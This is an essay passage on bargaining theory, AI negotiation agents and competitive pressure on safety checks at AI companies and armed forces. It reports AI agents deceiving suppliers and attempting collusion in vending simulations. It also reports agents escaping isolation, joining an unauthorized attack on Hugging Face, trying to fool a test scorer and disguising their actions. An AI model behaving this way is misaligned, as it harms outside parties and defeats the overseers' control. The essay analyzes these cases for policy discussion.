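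In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can entirely prevent this. Their theorem covers two sides who each know only what a deal is worth to them, can each refuse it, and cannot be sure in advance that a worthwhile deal exists. If both sides follow their own interests and no outsider adds money, any procedure will miss some deals that would have benefited both.

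The loss can be moderate. Suppose the value of the early launch and the burden of the overtime are each equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100,000. The launch is then worthwhile half the time. Under the best possible procedure, it goes ahead only when its value exceeds the burden by at least $25,000. This misses about 44% of the worthwhile launches, but those would gain the least, so the two sides still get 84% of the total benefit.

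An AI mediator faces the same limit however intelligent it is, because the limit comes from what people have a reason to tell it. A single owner could order the overtime without the workers' consent, but might do so even when the overtime would do more harm than good.

The theorem doesn't apply if the chief executive can impose a deal, because then neither side can refuse, or if the information can be checked, because then it is no longer private. For example, the two sides could let an AI system inspect the order book and the overtime records and report only whether a worthwhile deal exists. This would work better for sales figures than for how much a worker values a free weekend.

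### Sending an AI to negotiate

AI could also negotiate on each side's behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that mediators like the Habermas Machine save time for the mediator but not for the participants, who must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. An AI delegate given a person's views could do this for them. Because it would always be available, it could remove most of the delay from scheduling.

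In December 2025, about seventy people at the AI company Anthropic let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. The agents closed 186 deals worth a little over $20 each on average, according to *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026). The trial shows that people will honor deals their agents make, at least when they can easily afford a bad one. But a union would want to give its own approval to an agreement about jobs, and its members might need weeks to vote.

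Delegates do not always bargain well. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations between five leading models, each with a secret limit on the price it could accept. The most successful model opened with an aggressive offer and then gave ground gradually, which won it the largest share of the gains and the most deals. A model that conceded quickly won the smallest share and the fewest deals as a buyer. If an organization's factions can afford different models, its decisions might therefore favor the faction with the best negotiator. Even the strongest models missed some worthwhile deals, as the theorem would suggest.

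Giving AI delegates full information about the other side does not reliably help. Erdogan and colleagues gave ten models different amounts of this information and told each to maximize its own gain. In one game, two agents traded goods that they valued differently. Telling them the other side's exact values, rather than only which goods it preferred, lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 98% to 91% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72% to 86%. In an auction with three buyers and three sellers, full information reduced Claude Opus 5.5's gains from about 95% to 64%, because buyers offered less than sellers demanded. The agents used what they had learned to ask for more, and some good deals fell through.

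Faster offers may not shorten a standoff either. In a war of attrition like the one over France's budget, a side shows that it can withstand delay by holding out. Two AI delegates could exchange a thousand offers in an hour, but an hour's delay harms neither side much, so holding out that long proves very little. They might reach an impasse on the first afternoon and then wait as many months as people would have.

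## Competitive pressure on checks in AI companies and armed forces

AI companies compete intensely, and several have adopted written checks on their own behavior. The history of those checks since 2023 is some of the most direct evidence on whether competition removes them, though there are only a few cases and most are less than a year old.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach the next level of danger before it had adequate safeguards. The rule worked like a veto, although nobody outside the company could enforce it.

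On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that drops this commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its tests often did not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, such as security against hackers working for the most capable governments.

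In other statements, Anthropic put more weight on rivals. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes its argument that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition." Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead."

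Anthropic does not report ever having to pause or losing any customers because of the rule. It gave up the rule, which might have stopped the company, because it expected the cost to be too high. No slower company had to fail before the rule was dropped. But Anthropic kept the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that it had introduced in May 2025, which it says had a reasonable cost.

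The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and sets nonbinding public safety goals. In the terms of Eisenhardt's study, people who raise safety concerns still have a voice in decisions but no longer have a veto.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Mowshowitz, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Mowshowitz also asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. This worry is serious because companies copy one another. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, and they could copy the retreat just as quickly.

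Anthropic's argument depends on the assumptions that rivals would not slow down if it paused and that the world is safer with Anthropic near the front. Both may be true, but any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals could use the same argument to drop almost any check that slows it down.

### The OpenAI board's failed dismissal

OpenAI had a stronger formal check. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and the board's duty was to the mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced that he had been "not consistently candid" with them. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

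The board had the legal right to fire Altman, but keeping him out would have left OpenAI with almost no staff. Employees' threat to leave was credible because competition for staff was strong enough that a rich company could hire nearly all of them at once. They also had money at stake, since a planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Their threat protected Altman even though he lacked the extra votes that many founders have.

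However, the case is weaker evidence about safety checks than it may seem. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events and concluded that the board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also gave staff and investors little explanation. They might have won if they had explained their decision and lined up a successor.

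### Outside evaluators and Microsoft's draft code

Competition has also helped new checks spread. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recounts that Altman responded by promising the same at OpenAI.

Six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now work at Anthropic with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this arrangement as a way to be publicly accountable without publishing secrets. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

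METR has already used this freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that Anthropic's July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Because the evidence that best reveals a risk may also help a rival, competition limits even a check with no veto power.

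In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to the AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants METR. The last objection is the hardest to answer, since Anthropic has already withdrawn one commitment.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced assessments by four organizations, on narrower terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month investigation by a team of six into whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of its kind and its monitoring, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models. Apollo can publish what employees tell it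 only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the project but thinks it provides less access than Altman promised.

None of the published terms lets an evaluator delay a model, so these arrangements don't show whether a company under competitive pressure would accept a new veto. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators' findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

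Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI ranks human control above capability and above finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under this check, a model would have to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft would lose some customers to any rival whose model breaks the rule and finishes the job, but others, such as banks, may pay more for a model that stops. Customers' reactions are not yet known, because Microsoft had not used the draft in training when the article appeared, and it plans a revised version to guide development from 2027.

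### Businesses run by AI

Trials of AI-run businesses give early evidence of how a unified AI-driven actor might perform. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let a version of Anthropic's Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into selling metal cubes below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models and better tools, in which the shop had no loss in most weeks.

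Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI boss, named Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the boss approved roughly eight out of nine requests for lenient treatment of customers, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suspects that the business improved despite this boss. The two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, as one would expect in a firm of copies. Both were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such deals.

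Requiring the shopkeeper to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them helped more than the boss did. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the promises became more realistic. Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters." So an internal check was useful even though everyone in the business had the same goal. However, the trial changed too many things at once to measure how much of the improvement came from the check.

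*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs had moved on to AI-run stores and cafes by June 2026. The company also runs a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and tries to make as much money as it can in a year. Andon Labs (2026) reports in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $14,428, xAI's Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. When the three competed at the same location, none colluded, but all deceived suppliers. For example, Opus invented price histories and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

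In an earlier round, competing models tried to collude. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. The agents did not develop a common aim by operating in the same market, and a voluntary agreement did not hold once breaking it became profitable.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) bears most directly on whether scruples are a competitive disadvantage. Claude Opus 4.8 took part in fewer price cartels than earlier Claude models and generally behaved better, but it earned less. This fits Hendrycks's argument that selection favors systems with fewer constraints. However, the models differed in other ways, and cheating may be less profitable in a real market, where a cheated supplier can sue or can warn other suppliers.

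In the newest trial, three leading models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece in real money and no human help. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tracks the results. One business, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two sales and lost $503. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 businesses had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first because it spent little, losing an average of $89 per business. A cautious model does best when every business loses money, but most human start-ups would also lose money in their first three days.

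These results show that AI can already do much of the daily work of a small business but has not yet made such businesses reliably profitable. They can't show whether an AI-run business would outcompete a comparable one whose managers share power, because no trial has yet compared the two.

### Agents that cooperated without permission

The theory that AI-run firms will be unusually unified assumes that AI agents can coordinate easily and that they will serve their owner. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 supports the first assumption but not the second. During a test of hacking skills, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an unauthorized attack on Hugging Face.

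Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported these findings for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after working at OpenAI for a total of six days. In the personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

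The agents also seem to have overcome the free-rider problem that Olson thought would keep large groups from organizing. Some volunteered for experiments that put their own task at risk so that others could learn from the result. Agents pressed one another to accept such sacrifices and often helped even when they gained nothing. A manager would welcome this teamwork among 700 employees, provided they were working on the company's project.

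But all these agents were taking the same kind of test and trying to do well on it, which made cooperation easier. Agents working for different departments might have less in common. The investigation also covered only one week, and according to the essay, about 7% of the transcripts contained attempts to disguise what an agent was doing, so the investigators may have missed something.

An owner risks the organization becoming unified around its agents' aim instead of the owner's. Cotra fears that agents with a shared aim could gradually take control of an AI company as it hands them more of its work. The directors might still hold their vetoes, but the agents meant to carry out their decisions would be pursuing a different aim. A company that wants obedient agents therefore has a reason to keep separate monitors, even if it doesn't value pluralism.

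### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

Armed forces have a stronger reason than most companies to value speed. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, the US military's Maven system, which uses AI software from Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. The cause is disputed. Newsweek cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The system reportedly used Anthropic's Claude. Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what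 role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

Until the facts are clear, no one can conclude that faster targeting caused the deaths at Minab, since armies hit schools by mistake long before they had AI. But the deaths do show why the review of each target matters. If officers had to review 1,000 targets in a day and one person spent an hour on each, the job would take 125 people working eight-hour shifts. An army could keep a careful review without slowing the campaign much if it had enough trained people and let them work at the same time. More reviewers would not help, though, if they all relied on the same outdated record. At least one would need a separate source, such as a recent photograph.

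The number of targets also doesn't show whether speed helped win the war. Faster targeting doesn't correct a strategic mistake, such as the neglect of the Strait of Hormuz that Fukuyama described, and it leaves less time to notice one.

### How common rules change the contest

When a law requires every rival to keep a check, as with the safety sign-off for car seats, the check puts none of them at a competitive disadvantage. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

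In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Suppose two companies each choose whether to wait before using a new model, and one of them expects these profits:

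| | If the rival waits | If the rival doesn't wait |
|---|---|---|
| The company waits | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| The company doesn't wait | $12 billion | $8 billion |

The company earns more by not waiting, whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so neither waits and each earns $8 billion, although each would earn $10 billion if both waited. With a fine of more than $3 billion for not waiting, each company does better by waiting, and neither has to trust the other.

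A mandatory waiting period for all companies would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of internal checks. If a company's safety board takes 60 days to review a model and its rival has no such board, the company loses 60 days. If the law makes both wait 75 days, the review adds no delay. A 100-day review would still delay the company by 25 days, so companies would have a reason to finish their reviews within the waiting period. Pluralistic companies would benefit most, because they tend to need more time to agree.

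Lawsuits can have a similar effect without a new statute. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If skipping the wait in the example would do an average of $6 billion in harm to other people, the company would wait if it expected courts to make it pay for more than half of that. But courts act slowly and after the harm is done, and a company can't pay damages that exceed everything it owns.

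Nonprofits including Public Citizen went further on November 12, when they sued to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX from continuing to develop the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). An order against all five would slow them equally but, like any national rule, would not bind their foreign competitors.

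Suppose American developers are nine months ahead of a foreign rival and a 75-day wait delays each new generation of models by the full 75 days. They would lose their lead after four generations. The real delay would probably be shorter, since researchers could keep working with the older model while they waited. But a rule that weakens the countries that adopt it will be hard to maintain, which is a good reason for the letter's emphasis on an international effort.

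### Whether the rules protect incumbents

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, and an industry's largest companies rarely ask for rules that would hurt them. A $20 million risk assessment would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 40% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million.

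Amodei's plan partly avoids this because it applies only to the leading developers. The wait would also burden the company in the lead most, since a company that is catching up doesn't have a much stronger model to hold back. But a small company that reached the frontier would suddenly face the full burden, and that prospect might deter investors from funding it. Government power to block training could also become a way to favor companies with political connections.

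As with the licensing of engineers, the law could require safety tests without capping the number of developers or letting existing developers help decide who gets a license. A government could also pay for the tests, which would remove most of the burden on small companies.

Common rules can therefore preserve checks while reducing the number of independent competitors. The industry would be less pluralistic overall if each company kept its safety board but only two companies remained. Congress had not passed any of the major proposals by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), so there is no evidence yet on which effect would be larger.
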